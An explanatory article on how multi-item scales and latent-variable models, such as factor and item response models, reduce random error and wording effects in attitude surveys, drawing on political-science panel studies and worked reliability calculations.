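# Multi-item scales and latent-variable models as a remedy for wording-sensitive survey questions

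## What a single survey question can and cannot show

Multi-item scales and latent-variable models measure an attitude from a person's answers to several survey questions instead of one. A multi-item scale combines the answers into a single score. A latent-variable model treats the answers as signs of an attitude that nobody can observe directly, and estimates each person's position on it. Psychologists and political scientists use these methods because the answer to any one question depends partly on its wording, and people often answer the same question differently the second time they hear it.

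The basic unit of a survey is the item, which is one question or statement with a fixed set of answers. A polling organisation puts the item to a sample, often about a thousand people, drawn from a larger population, and reports the share who gave each answer, called the marginal. A headline that 60% of Americans favour some law reports a marginal. If the sample is good, that figure is a fair estimate of how the whole population would have answered the same wording. It does not show that the population would have answered a differently worded question the same way, or that the people in that 60% would give the same answer next month.

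### Shifting marginals and unstable answers

The label "wording-sensitive" can refer to either of those problems. Sometimes a rewording changes the overall distribution of answers in the sample. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith 1987) reports that in the 1985 General Social Survey of American adults, 64.7% of respondents asked about "assistance to the poor" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 19.3% of those asked about "welfare". The size of such effects is hard to predict. When YouGov asked half of a sample about "government welfare" and the other half about "government assistance" in 2024, using otherwise identical questions, the answers did not differ significantly.

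Many people can also change their answers while the overall percentages barely move. In January 1980, and again in June, interviewers for the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1992) puts the share in favour at about 41% in January and 43% in June. Yet only about half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. Of those who chose the midpoint in January, roughly one in five chose it again in June.

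The political scientist Philip Converse had drawn attention to this instability in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy item, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. The correlation between people's answers at two interviews was weak for every policy item and far weaker than for party loyalty. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the correlation should have been weaker over four years than over two.

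### The four-option abortion item

An item that American election surveys have used for decades shows how the text itself can produce unstable answers. It offers four positions on what the law should be:

1. Abortion should never be legal.
2. It should be legal only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.
3. It should be legal for other reasons too, but only once the need for it has been clearly established.
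4. A woman should always be able to obtain one as a matter of personal choice.

"Never" and "always" are plain words, so a person who holds either view can recognize the matching option a year later. Option 3 requires a clearly established need but doesn't define need or specify whether the woman, a doctor or a court must be satisfied of it. No option mentions the stage of pregnancy. Someone who would allow abortion for any reason in the first twelve weeks, and afterwards only to save the woman's life, would find option 4 too permissive about the later months and option 2 too strict about the early ones. Option 3 would demand a proof of need that this person would not require at ten weeks. Any choice is a compromise, and the person may choose differently next time. Position in the list matters too, because a middle answer can shift in either direction and an end answer in only one.

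Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, describe the same problem in a cruder question. A person who would permit abortion only when the mother's life is in danger may choose at random when asked simply whether they favour or oppose legal abortion.

A more exact question can draw steady answers. Good Authority's *The deep complexity of public opinion about abortion* (2026) describes work in which the political scientist Natalie Hernandez and her co-authors asked people up to which week of pregnancy they would permit an abortion for each of six reasons. Respondents gave very similar answers eight weeks later, about as stable as their approval of the president. In another survey, answers to one of the standard, vaguer questions also held fairly steady over four years. Most people therefore seem to have a lasting view on abortion, which a vague question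 may blur. But many Americans have thought about abortion, so the result may not carry over to foreign aid or housing policy.

The old item also produces systematic error. *Simplified or Misunderstood?*, a study of 69,752 respondents, reports that Democrats and Republicans who pick the same option want different laws, and that people who want similar laws pick different options according to their party. Repeating the item would reproduce this error. The overall distribution of answers also depends on which item is used. According to the book chapter *Intense Ambivalence*, the traditional item shows a majority of Americans either opposing abortion outright or accepting it only in cases of rape, incest or danger to life, while newer items show as many people at the pro-choice extreme as at the pro-life one.

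### Why answers change

Converse's explanation was that many people had no opinion on these issues, did not like to admit it to an interviewer, and picked an answer more or less at random. In the strict version that Converse tested, part of the public holds a view that never changes and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. An item on the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power fitted this model almost perfectly; the other items fitted it less well. Under the model, if 65% of people took the same side both times, only 30% held a real opinion, because half of the other 70% would match by chance. Converse also found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it, and concluded that the questions worked well enough for anyone who cared about the subject.

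*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) argues that people do have settled attitudes, but vague questions and answer categories scatter their answers around those attitudes. Achen estimated the size of this scatter, applied the estimate to the earlier findings, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions. This explanation also fits the 65% match rate. If everyone has a real opinion and reports it correctly about 77% of the time, about 60% of people will report it correctly twice and about 5% will report it incorrectly twice, so about 65% will give matching answers.

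Zaller and Feldman reject both accounts. They argue that Converse was too quick to treat unstable answers as a sign of having no attitude, and that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variance, even though it made up half or more of the variance in a typical item. They propose that most people hold a mix of considerations, or reasons for leaning one way or the other, which often conflict. When asked a question, people average over whichever considerations come to mind, and recent events or earlier questions make some easier to recall. In May, a schoolteacher in their study wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention the schools. The teacher did not seem torn either time.

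Their test used a two-wave survey in 1987, with 457 people in the first wave and 360 in the second. Interviewers asked respondents to talk through what each policy question brought to mind. When people had to discuss both sides of an issue before answering, about three quarters showed some conflict. Among respondents who explained their answers only after giving them, those whose remarks across both interviews all pointed the same way repeated their answer on job guarantees 91% of the time, compared with 50% for those whose remarks were evenly divided. This fits the theory, but the evenly divided group had only seven members, and coders disagreed about 10 to 15% of the remarks. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* notes that later research has given only mixed support to ambivalence as a predictor of stable opinions.

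The theory has an advantage over the other two in that it also covers shifts in the marginal. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among people who were first asked about American reporters in Russia. If the earlier question brings fairness to mind, the balance of considerations changes for many people at once.

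Agreement between two interviews cannot show which account of changing answers is right. A person with 77% of their considerations on one side, who answers from whichever single one comes to mind, will match their earlier answer 65% of the time, and so could a person with a fixed opinion who is asked a vague question. The accounts differ on what a better measurement could find. Achen holds that there is a fixed attitude under the noise. Zaller and Feldman hold that there is a central tendency, the balance of a person's considerations, which may be stable even though single answers are not. Converse holds that many people have no real attitude to measure on many issues. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which models measurement error in American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports a surprising degree of stability across many policy areas. This is evidence against the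 bleakest reading of Converse, but it does little to distinguish the other two accounts, since both include something stable beneath the changing answers.

### Reliability

All three accounts can use the same simple model, in which a person's answer is the sum of an attitude and a random error:

answer = attitude + error

If the error is unrelated to the attitude, the variance of the answers (how widely they spread across people) is the variance of the attitudes plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share that belongs to the attitudes:

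reliability = variance of attitudes / variance of answers

A reliability of 1 means that the answers contain no random error, and a reliability of 0.5 means that half of their variance is random error. Random error also weakens an item's correlations with other variables, which cannot exceed the square root of the item's reliability, or about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5.

The correlation between two interviews is not enough to estimate reliability, because people may really have changed their minds in between. Three interviews are enough if reliability is the same each time, errors at different interviews are unrelated, and any change after the second interview depends only on where the person stood then. Noise lowers every observed correlation by the same factor, the reliability, while real change accumulates from one interval to the next. Multiplying the correlation between interviews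 1 and 2 by the correlation between 2 and 3, then dividing by the correlation between 1 and 3, therefore gives the reliability. With correlations of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.32, for instance, the reliability is 0.5, and the underlying attitudes at neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.8. When all three correlations are equal, as they roughly were in Converse's data, the formula attributes all the instability to error. It does not separate error caused by a vague question from error caused by a respondent with nothing to report.

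Alwin and Krosnick applied a model of this kind to 96 attitude items from five American panels, each with three interviews. The average reliability was 0.58. Items about candidates and parties were the most reliable, at a little over 0.7, while items about policy averaged 0.54 and items about people's sense of political influence averaged 0.48. Seven-point scales with a verbal label on every point averaged 0.78, against 0.57 for those with labels only at the two ends, though this comparison rests on thirteen items. Rating scales with more points were generally more reliable, but three-point scales were less reliable than scales with two or four, so a middle option may reduce reliability on a short scale. Offering a "don't know" answer did not improve reliability, which is some evidence against the idea that the noise comes mainly from people with no opinion who feel obliged to give one.

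The differences by schooling, on the other hand, support Converse's view. In the 1980 panel, average reliability rose from 0.61 among people who had not finished secondary school to 0.77 among college graduates, although both groups answered essentially the same items. Faulty questions alone would not easily explain this difference, unless schooling also makes people better at interpreting vague questions. Age made less difference, and reliability dropped clearly only among the oldest respondents in the same panel. Alwin and Krosnick think that respondents and questions both contribute, but they warn that topic and format overlap too much in their data to separate their effects cleanly. The estimates also depend on the time between interviews. Reliability averaged 0.72 when interviews were about two months apart or less and 0.51 when they were two years apart, probably in part because people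 interviewed again sooner remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

Policy items have a reliability of about 0.54, so nearly half of the variation in answers to a typical one is random error, which averaging several items can reduce. High reliability does not rule out the kind of effect Smith found, because an error that is the same for every respondent adds nothing to the variance. If the word "welfare" lowered everyone's support by the same amount, the item could have a reliability of 0.8 and still misstate how many people want more help for the poor. Random error distorts the overall percentages less. If 70% of people favour a policy and everyone reports their view correctly 77% of the time, about 61% will say they favour it, which is still a majority.

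## How averaging many questions reduces random error

When a survey asks about one subject several times in different words, averaging a person's answers partly cancels the random errors in them. Someone who mildly favours more help for the poor may misread one question and give too harsh an answer, then give too generous an answer to the next because of a recent news story. The average of the two is likely to be closer to the person's attitude than a single answer, and the average of ten is likely to be closer still.

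The size of the gain follows from the model of an answer as an attitude plus a random error. A researcher first recodes the items so that a high score always points the same way, for example towards less government help. Suppose that K items all measure the same attitude, each with the same amount of random error. The average of a person's answers is then

average = attitude + (sum of the K errors) / K

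The attitude comes through whole because it is part of every answer, while the errors shrink. If they are independent, meaning that a person's error on one item gives no clue to the error on another, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, or K times the error variance of one item. Dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K², so

error variance of the average = (K × error variance of one item) / K² = error variance of one item / K

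Four items therefore leave a quarter of the error variance, and the typical error is half as large.

The reduction in error from averaging depends on the errors being independent across questions. A respondent who agrees with every statement, whatever its content, makes a similar error each time, and averaging does not remove it. Asking the same question ten times would also help little, because people would misread a vague phrase the same way each time or repeat their earlier answer. Scales use different questions partly for this reason.

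### The Spearman–Brown formula

Putting the smaller error variance into the definition of reliability gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of K items = (K × r) / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one item. Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula, after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who each published a version of it in 1910.

If an item has a reliability of 0.49 and its answers have a variance of 1, attitudes account for 0.49 of that variance and random error for 0.51. Averaging ten such items cuts the error variance to 0.051, so the average has a reliability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.051), or about 0.91. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result, as 4.9 / 5.41. Two items would reach 0.66, four would reach 0.79 and twenty-five would reach 0.96. The first three extra items raise reliability by 0.30, and the next twenty-one raise it by only 0.17.

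Real items are rarely interchangeable, although the derivation assumes they are. The formula still works well for dissimilar items drawn at random from a large pool if the scale is already long or the items share a single latent dimension (one unobserved attitude behind all the answers). When a short scale mixes several dimensions, the formula's predictions for longer scales are too high, by as much as 0.12 in simulated scales with five dimensions.

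### Stability in American panels

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) applied this reasoning to the unstable answers that Converse had found. They used panels from the American National Election Studies with interviews two or more years apart. They grouped the items into broad areas, such as the government's role in the economy or moral issues, and rescaled every item to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then combined the items in each area by principal-component factor analysis, which gives more weight to items that vary with the rest. They filled in estimated answers for people who had skipped a few questions.

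Across five issue scales from the 1990s, the correlation between people's scores at two interviews averaged 0.77, compared with 0.46 for single items. For party identification, the standard example of a lasting political attitude, it was 0.79. On this evidence, Americans' views about the economy or moral questions were nearly as stable as their party loyalties, though they looked much less stable when measured with single questions.

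The researchers used a simulation to measure the gain from adding items. They drew random sets of each size from 23 economic items in the 1990 and 1992 interviews, built a scale from each set in both years, and correlated the two scales. The average correlation rose from 0.41 with one item to 0.76 with all 23.

Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, puts random error at about half of the variance in a typical issue item and perhaps a seventh for party identification. Alwin and Krosnick used a different method and found a similar amount of error in policy items, with an average reliability of 0.54. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (2025) gives a much lower estimate for issue questions, attributing 23% of the variance to random error and 76% to valid differences between people. That study used a multitrait design, which usually means asking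 people the same questions in more than one format within a single survey. A passing mood or consideration that lasts through the interview would then count as valid variance, but in a panel with two years between interviews it would count as error. If the lower figure is right for a given purpose, four items are enough to bring reliability above 0.9.

The 1/K model also implies that, if reliability is the same in both years, the correlation between the two scale scores in the simulation should equal the correlation between the underlying attitudes multiplied by the scale's reliability. Suppose the attitudes correlate at 0.79 and the signal-to-noise ratio for one item, which is the attitude variance divided by the error variance, is 0.95. One item then has a reliability of 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of scales with more items.

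| Items in the scale | Correlation predicted by the model | Correlation observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 23 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The model's predictions are roughly right for the smallest and largest numbers of items, but the observed correlation rises more slowly over the first few items than the model predicts. This is probably because the model treats everything the items do not share as random noise. Someone may, for example, hold a lasting view about government-guaranteed jobs that does not follow from their general outlook on the economy. That view makes their answer to the jobs question more stable from year to year, which raises the correlation for a single item. Averaging then dilutes the view along with the noise, so the correlation rises more slowly as items are added.

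A small change to the model shows this could account for the whole misfit. The changed model attributes 20% of an item's variance to the shared attitude, 29% to a lasting view on that item alone and 51% to random error, and it assumes that both lasting parts correlate at 0.84 between interviews. It predicts correlations of 0.41, 0.57 and 0.76, which match the observed values. This close fit is weak evidence, because the model has three adjustable quantities and only three numbers to match, and because items that fall into several clusters would produce a similar curve. Still, the estimate of random error remains at about half of an item's variance. The change also implies that a long scale removes some real opinions about particular policies along with the error.

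### Predicting the vote

Random error weakens correlations, so it also makes issues seem to influence votes less than they do. If another predictor of the vote is correlated with a noisy issue item and measured with less error, as party identification is, that predictor's estimated effect includes part of the issue's effect.

Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this on votes in the 1992 and 1996 presidential elections. One version of their model included each issue item separately, alongside party identification and a measure of general ideology. The average coefficient for an economic item was 0.09 in 1992 and 0.07 in 1996, and only 9% and 15% of those coefficients were statistically significant. The other version replaced the items with one economic scale and one moral scale. The economic scale had a coefficient of 0.33 in 1992 and 0.52 in 1996, and the moral scale had coefficients of 0.43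 and 0.29. Using the scales reduced the coefficient for party identification from 1.18 to 0.99 in 1992 and from 0.99 to 0.86 in 1996. The coefficients of the two scales summed to 0.76 in 1992 and 0.81 in 1996, fairly close to the coefficient for party identification.

Part of the contrast arises because a scale combines into one coefficient an effect that twenty related items would split among them, so the scale's coefficient would be larger even if the items contained no error. The version with separate items fitted the votes somewhat better, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.70 against 0.62 in 1992, but a model with many more predictors nearly always fits its own data better. The fall in the party coefficient is better evidence, because reducing error in the issue measures should produce such a fall. The results do show that researchers who looked at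 one item at a time and found little effect had no good grounds for concluding that voters ignore issues.

### Whose opinions are stable

If many people have no real opinions, as Converse believed, averaging should help those who follow politics and do little for everyone else. Ansolabehere and colleagues found a fairly small difference, with correlations over time on average 0.15 higher among people with high political knowledge than among those with low knowledge. Less educated people's averaged answers were also as consistent with one another as more educated people's single answers. Both results suggested that the main problem was vague or badly worded questions, which would affect everybody.

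Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argue that this comparison used the wrong kind of knowledge. Knowing who the chief justice is may have little to do with having a steady view on health insurance. They argue that it matters more whether people know which positions belong with which party. Their argument doesn't depend on whether people learn the parties' positions first and then adopt and keep their own party's, or learn them because they already care about the issue.

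They used panels that had asked people to place themselves and the parties or candidates on the same policy scales. These came from the United States in the 1970s and 1990s and from Britain between 1992 and 2001, and the researchers ran another of their own in 2015 and 2016. They counted a respondent as knowing the parties' positions on an issue only if the respondent put the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the more conservative one at both interviews. Requiring the correct order twice reduced the number of lucky guesses. They then built multi-item scales in the same way as Ansolabehere and colleagues.

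The American panel of 1972 and 1976 included four economic items, on taxing the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Using four items instead of one raised the average correlation between answers in the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, much as the earlier work would predict. General political knowledge made little difference. When the sample was divided into fifths by knowledge, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.67 in each. But it was 0.88 among people who had placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Across the panels with four-item scales, the averages for these two groups were 0.82 and 0.34.

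Adding items also did little for people who could not place the parties on any of the issues. To see whether a much longer scale would help, Freeder and colleagues used a 25-item economic scale from 1992 and 1996 that Ansolabehere and colleagues had used. Most of its items had no placement questions, so they divided people by general political knowledge instead. The correlation rose from 0.49 with one item to 0.86 with 25 in the most knowledgeable fifth, and from 0.22 to 0.52 in the least knowledgeable fifth.

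From the placement results, Freeder and colleagues estimate that 25 to 50% of Americans had at least moderately stable views, which they define as a correlation of 0.70 or more. Among people who knew the parties' positions, those who disagreed with their own party on an issue usually gave unstable answers about it, except on issues such as abortion and marijuana. Since only 70 to 80% of the people who knew the positions also agreed with their party, Freeder and colleagues lower the estimate to between 20 and 40%.

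The evidence about disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the study sorts people by their answers at the first interview. If a Democrat with a steady liberal view gives a conservative answer by mistake, the study counts that person as disagreeing with the party, and a return to the liberal answer four years later looks like a change of mind. Measurement error alone would therefore make people who disagree with their party seem less stable than people who agree with it.

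The gap between people who can and cannot place the parties is harder to explain away, because it appears in how far people moved as well as in the correlations. Freeder and colleagues found that people moved an average of 0.76 points on a seven-point scale, and that those who placed the parties correctly on four issues moved about a third of a point less than those who placed them correctly on none. People who cannot place the parties tend to have average scores close to the middle, because they combine strongly liberal answers with strongly conservative ones. That narrow spread alone would lower their correlation, but it would also tend to reduce how far they moved.

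Another possibility is that some respondents find the survey's scales confusing, and so misplace both the parties and themselves. Turney (2021) finds some support for this idea in *Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems*. The usual seven-point scales have labels only at the ends, and undergraduates interviewed about them were unsure how to turn their beliefs about a party into a position. A simpler format raised measured knowledge among the least educated respondents, but it would raise the estimated share of the public that knows the parties' positions by only about five percentage points.

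Freeder and colleagues also compared each person's answers across issues. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they could place the parties on it. Since the comparison is within one person, general trouble with the scales or inattention to the survey cannot explain this difference. Familiarity with a particular issue still could, because someone who understands an issue may find it easier both to place the parties on it and to give their own position.

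### What the rise in stability can show

Freeder and colleagues raise a further objection to every study of this kind. They treat a person's answer as the sum of a true attitude and three sorts of noise, which come from faulty measurement, from whichever considerations happened to come to mind, and from not knowing where the parties stand. Averaging reduces all three. Achen would therefore expect stability to rise as a scale grows longer, but so would Zaller and Feldman, and Ansolabehere and colleagues were too quick to treat the rise as evidence that the questions were at fault.

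The rise in correlation counts against the view that people with little political knowledge answer purely at random, since the average of 25 coin tosses does not predict the average of the next 25. In the least knowledgeable fifth, the correlation more than doubled as the scale grew, and it was still rising slightly at the end, from 0.50 with 20 items to 0.52 with 25. Their answers must therefore partly reflect some lasting leaning. Ansolabehere and colleagues explain this part of the evidence better, and their claim that single items understate the stability of opinion holds for the least informed as well as the best informed.

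Their explanation accounts less well for the remaining gap. Even if a single item had a reliability of only 0.25 among the least knowledgeable, a scale of 25 such items would have a reliability of 0.89. If these people's opinions were as stable as everyone else's, their correlation should therefore have been much closer to 0.86 than to 0.52. Either their views on the economy really change more, or their answers to the 25 questions do not reflect a single attitude. Freeder and colleagues have a good explanation for both possibilities, since people who do not know which positions go together have less reason to hold them together or to keep them over time.

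Other panels also suggest a mixture. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey compared two models on 183 attitude and behaviour items that the General Social Survey put to the same Americans between 2006 and 2014. A model in which people have settled dispositions fitted the answers better than one in which they actively update their views, although the pattern was complicated. By contrast, *Neither a trait nor wildly fluctuating*, which followed populist attitudes in Germany over six interviews, found stable attitudes in only about one person in three. Those people's attitudes were more closely linked to their vote.

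The share of Americans with stable opinions may well have grown since the panels that Freeder and colleagues used. Turney finds that 50 to 60% of the public knew the parties' positions on most major issues by 2012 to 2016, up from 30% at most in the 1970s. On four questions asked in both 1972 and 2012, the average share of correct placements rose from 48% to 70%. Knowledge grew about as much among people who pay little attention to politics as among those who pay a lot, probably because the parties had moved further apart and their differences were easier to see.

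A reliability figure for a whole sample averages over very different people. A ten-item scale with a reliability of 0.91 may measure the views of a committed partisan very accurately and those of someone who ignores politics much less accurately.

### When one item is enough

Some single items are reliable enough without averaging. If random error makes up only a seventh of the variance in party identification, its reliability is about 0.86. By the Spearman–Brown formula, matching that would require averaging about six policy items that each have a reliability of 0.49. Party identification can be this reliable because people know which party they belong to and need to know little else to answer the question.

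Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, estimated the reliability of 293 items from panels interviewed three times. Reliability was above 0.85 for 62 items and between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 71. Questions of fact, especially those about a person's background and religion, were generally more reliable than questions of opinion. Fifteen items fell below 0.40, and most of those concerned racial stereotypes or discrimination by race or sex.

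Research on health and work points to a similar rule. *Undergraduates' workplace learning in health sciences education* reviews the arguments and concludes that a single item is usually acceptable when what it measures is concrete, narrow and clearly defined, or when the study does not need much precision. "Did you vote?" is specific enough, but "How much should the government do for the poor?" is not, because people can reasonably take it to mean cash benefits, health care or jobs. *The Use of Single-Item Ratings Versus Traditional Multiple-Item Questionnaires* found that one rating of depression or anxiety usually agreed with the longer subscale for it. One rating did poorly for insomnia, which can mean trouble falling asleep or trouble staying asleep. *Undergraduates' workplace learning* also counts brevity as an advantage, since people who have to answer a string of similar questions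 get frustrated and leave more of them blank.

How many items a survey needs also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Averaging over a thousand respondents cancels most of their independent errors, as long as those errors are as likely to go one way as the other. A single rating may then be enough to compare the average positions of two large groups. Placing one person on a scale, or estimating how strongly an attitude is related to the vote, requires several items because errors do not cancel across people in the same way.

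### When another item helps

Ansolabehere's advice to survey designers is to ask more questions on each issue. But as Ansolabehere also notes, an extra item may not improve a simple average if it contains much more error than the items already there. The exact limit follows from the same algebra. Suppose that a scale has K items with an average error variance of E, and that a new item measures the same attitude with an error variance of V. The error variance of the average is E / K before the addition and (K × E + V) / (K + 1)² afterwards. The second quantity is smaller whenever

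V < (2 + 1/K) × E

Adding a second item reduces the random error of the average as long as its error variance is less than three times that of the first. For an eleventh item, the limit is 2.1 times the average error variance of the first ten. If those ten each have a reliability of 0.49, the eleventh improves the scale as long as its reliability is above about 0.31.

Most policy items would pass this test, but the benefit of adding items soon becomes small. An eleventh item as good as the others would raise reliability from 0.906 to 0.914, which may not be worth the respondent's time. The test also assumes that the new item measures the same attitude as the rest. A very reliable question about abortion would make an economic scale worse. The test applies only when every item counts equally. If a researcher gives noisier items less weight, even a poor item can add a little information, but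 the researcher then has to estimate from the answers how good each item is.

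## How factor and item response models estimate an attitude

A plain average gives every item the same weight, even if one question is clear and another is so vague that people answer it almost at random. It also assumes that all the items measure the same attitude. A latent-variable model uses the pattern of answers to estimate how closely each item is related to the attitude, and a model with only one attitude will usually fit badly if the answers reflect more than one. Some models also estimate how far along the attitude dimension a person must be to agree with each item, which lets researchers compare people who answered different questions.

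### The factor model

A factor model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = average answer to the item + loading × latent position + remainder

The latent position is the person's place on the latent dimension. It has no natural units or zero point, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in the sample. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the latent position rises by one unit. The remainder is everything else that affects the answer to that item, including random error and any lasting view specific to that item.

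If the researcher rescales the answers to a standard deviation of 1 as well, the loading is the correlation between the item and the latent dimension. Its square is the share of the item's variance that the dimension explains. A loading of 0.7 therefore matches the reliability of 0.49 in the earlier examples if the remaining variance is all random error, which the researcher cannot check using answers from a single interview.

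Researchers can work out the loadings from the correlations between items. If the remainders are independent, two items correlate only because both depend on the latent dimension, so

correlation between two items = loading of one × loading of the other

Suppose three items about help for the poor correlate at 0.56 (items 1 and 2), 0.48 (items 1 and 3) and 0.42 (items 2 and 3). Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of item 1's loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for item 2 and 0.6 for item 3.

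Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, which leaves none to test the model. A fourth item adds one loading but three correlations. If item 4 correlates at 0.40 with item 1, its loading should be 0.5, and it should correlate at 0.35 with item 2 and 0.30 with item 3. If its correlation with item 3 is 0.55 instead, those two items must have something else in common, such as an unusual phrase or a second attitude. With many items, no set of loadings reproduces every correlation exactly, so software searches for the set that comes closest.

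To estimate one person's position, the researcher weights each answer by the item's loading divided by the variance of its remainder. An item with a loading of 0.8 has a remainder variance of 0.36 and a weight of about 2.2. That is more than three times the weight of an item with a loading of 0.5, which is about 0.67. The resulting factor score still contains error because it combines noisy answers.

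### Choosing the number of dimensions

Researchers usually begin with one dimension, check which correlations the model fails to reproduce, and add another if the failures are large and form a pattern. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, work through an example with six ability tests that 301 pupils took in the 1930s. Three measured verbal skill, and the other three measured speed at simple tasks such as adding numbers and counting dots.

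In a model with one dimension, the verbal tests had loadings of about 0.8 and the speed tests had loadings between 0.17 and 0.26. By the rule above, the adding and dot-counting tests should correlate at only 0.03. In a model with separate verbal and speed dimensions, those two tests had loadings of 0.58 and 0.71, which imply a correlation of 0.41. Adding the second dimension reduced the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations from 0.11 to 0.03. Researchers often accept a model if this gap is below 0.08, although McNeish and Wolf concede that such cut-offs are imprecise and that the right ones depend on the data and the model.

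Coefficient alpha, the most common estimate of reliability, would not have revealed the problem. It depends on how strongly the items correlate and how many there are. For the six tests together it was 0.72, above the 0.70 that many researchers treat as adequate, even though the tests measured two abilities that were only weakly related.

When a model has two or more dimensions, many orientations of the axes reproduce the correlations equally well. Researchers normally choose one in which each item loads heavily on only one dimension, then name each dimension after reading its items. In the 2004 British Social Attitudes survey, 32 questions about redistribution fall on two dimensions, one about taking from the rich and one about giving to the poor. Averaging all 32 would give the same middling score to someone who wants high taxes on the rich and very little help for the poor as to someone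 with moderate views on both.

### The item response model

The factor model suits answers that vary continuously, or nearly so. It is awkward for yes-or-no answers, because a weighted sum can predict a chance of agreeing that is below zero or above 100%. An item response model avoids this by using an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a person agrees with an item is

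P(agree) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's latent position, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability of agreeing is one half. Discrimination determines how steeply that probability rises as θ increases. When θ is one unit above b, the probability is 62% if a is 0.5 and 88% if a is 2.

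Wording affects both parameters. A harsher phrasing raises b, because only people further along the dimension will accept it. In Smith's comparison, 64.7% of respondents wanted more spending on "assistance to the poor" and 19.3% wanted more on "welfare". Suppose both wordings measure the same attitude with a discrimination of 1.7, and the attitude is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The percentages then imply a difficulty of −0.53 for "assistance to the poor" and 1.23 for "welfare". A person with an average attitude would have a 71% chance of wanting more spending under the first wording and an 11% chance under the second.

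The model places both wordings, and the people who answered them, on one scale. A respondent who wants more spent on "welfare" gets a higher estimate than one who wants more spent on "assistance to the poor", because fewer people support more spending on "welfare". The model does not identify either wording as correct. The calculation relies on the two groups having the same attitudes on average, which is reasonable to assume because the survey split them at random. Without a random split, researchers need other items that both groups answered. If the word "welfare" also brings in a separate attitude, such as a view of the people who receive it, the item's higher difficulty describes only part of the word's effect on answers.

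Vaguer phrasing lowers an item's discrimination, a. If some people take "help for the poor" to mean emergency food and others take it to mean a guaranteed income, they are in effect answering items of different difficulty. Agreement then rises more slowly with the attitude, because it also depends on how each person read the question. Suppose a clear item has a discrimination of 1.7. If the difficulty that readers perceive in a vague version varies with a standard deviation of 1, that version's discrimination is only about 1.2.

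Many surveys offer ordered answers, such as strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree. The graded response model, a common extension, gives such an item one discrimination and a separate difficulty for each step up the list:

P(this answer or a higher one) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b for that step)))

Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each answer. With a discrimination of 2 and steps at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, a person at 0.5 has about a 2% chance of strongly disagreeing, 25% of disagreeing, 61% of agreeing and 12% of strongly agreeing. The steps can be unevenly spaced, whereas a plain average scores the answers 1 to 4 and so treats the move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the move from "disagree" to "agree".

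Researchers can apply a factor model to discrete answers by assuming that each answer reflects a continuous leaning. The resulting model is nearly the same as an item response model, with a loading of 0.7 corresponding to a discrimination of about 1.7.

### Equal totals, different estimates

Suppose a survey has two clear items, on whether the government should guarantee jobs and whether it should pay for everyone's health insurance, each with a discrimination of 2. It also has two vague items, on whether the economy should work for everyone and whether leaders should do more for ordinary people, each with a discrimination of 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, all four have a difficulty of 0. Anna agrees with the clear items and disagrees with the vague ones, while Ben does the opposite. Each agrees with two of the four items.

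The model estimates each person's position as the value of θ that makes their set of four answers most probable. The probability of the set is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers.

| Latent position | Probability of Anna's answers | Probability of Ben's answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.86 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 0 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.86 | 11.2% | 0.8% |

The model estimates Anna's attitude at 0.86 and Ben's at −0.86, the positions at which their answers are most probable. A person at 0.86 would disagree with each vague item 39% of the time, so Anna's answers to those items are not surprising. The same person would disagree with each clear item only 15% of the time, so Ben is unlikely to be at that position. If all four items had the same discrimination, Anna and Ben would get identical estimates, because the estimates would depend only on how many items each person agreed with.

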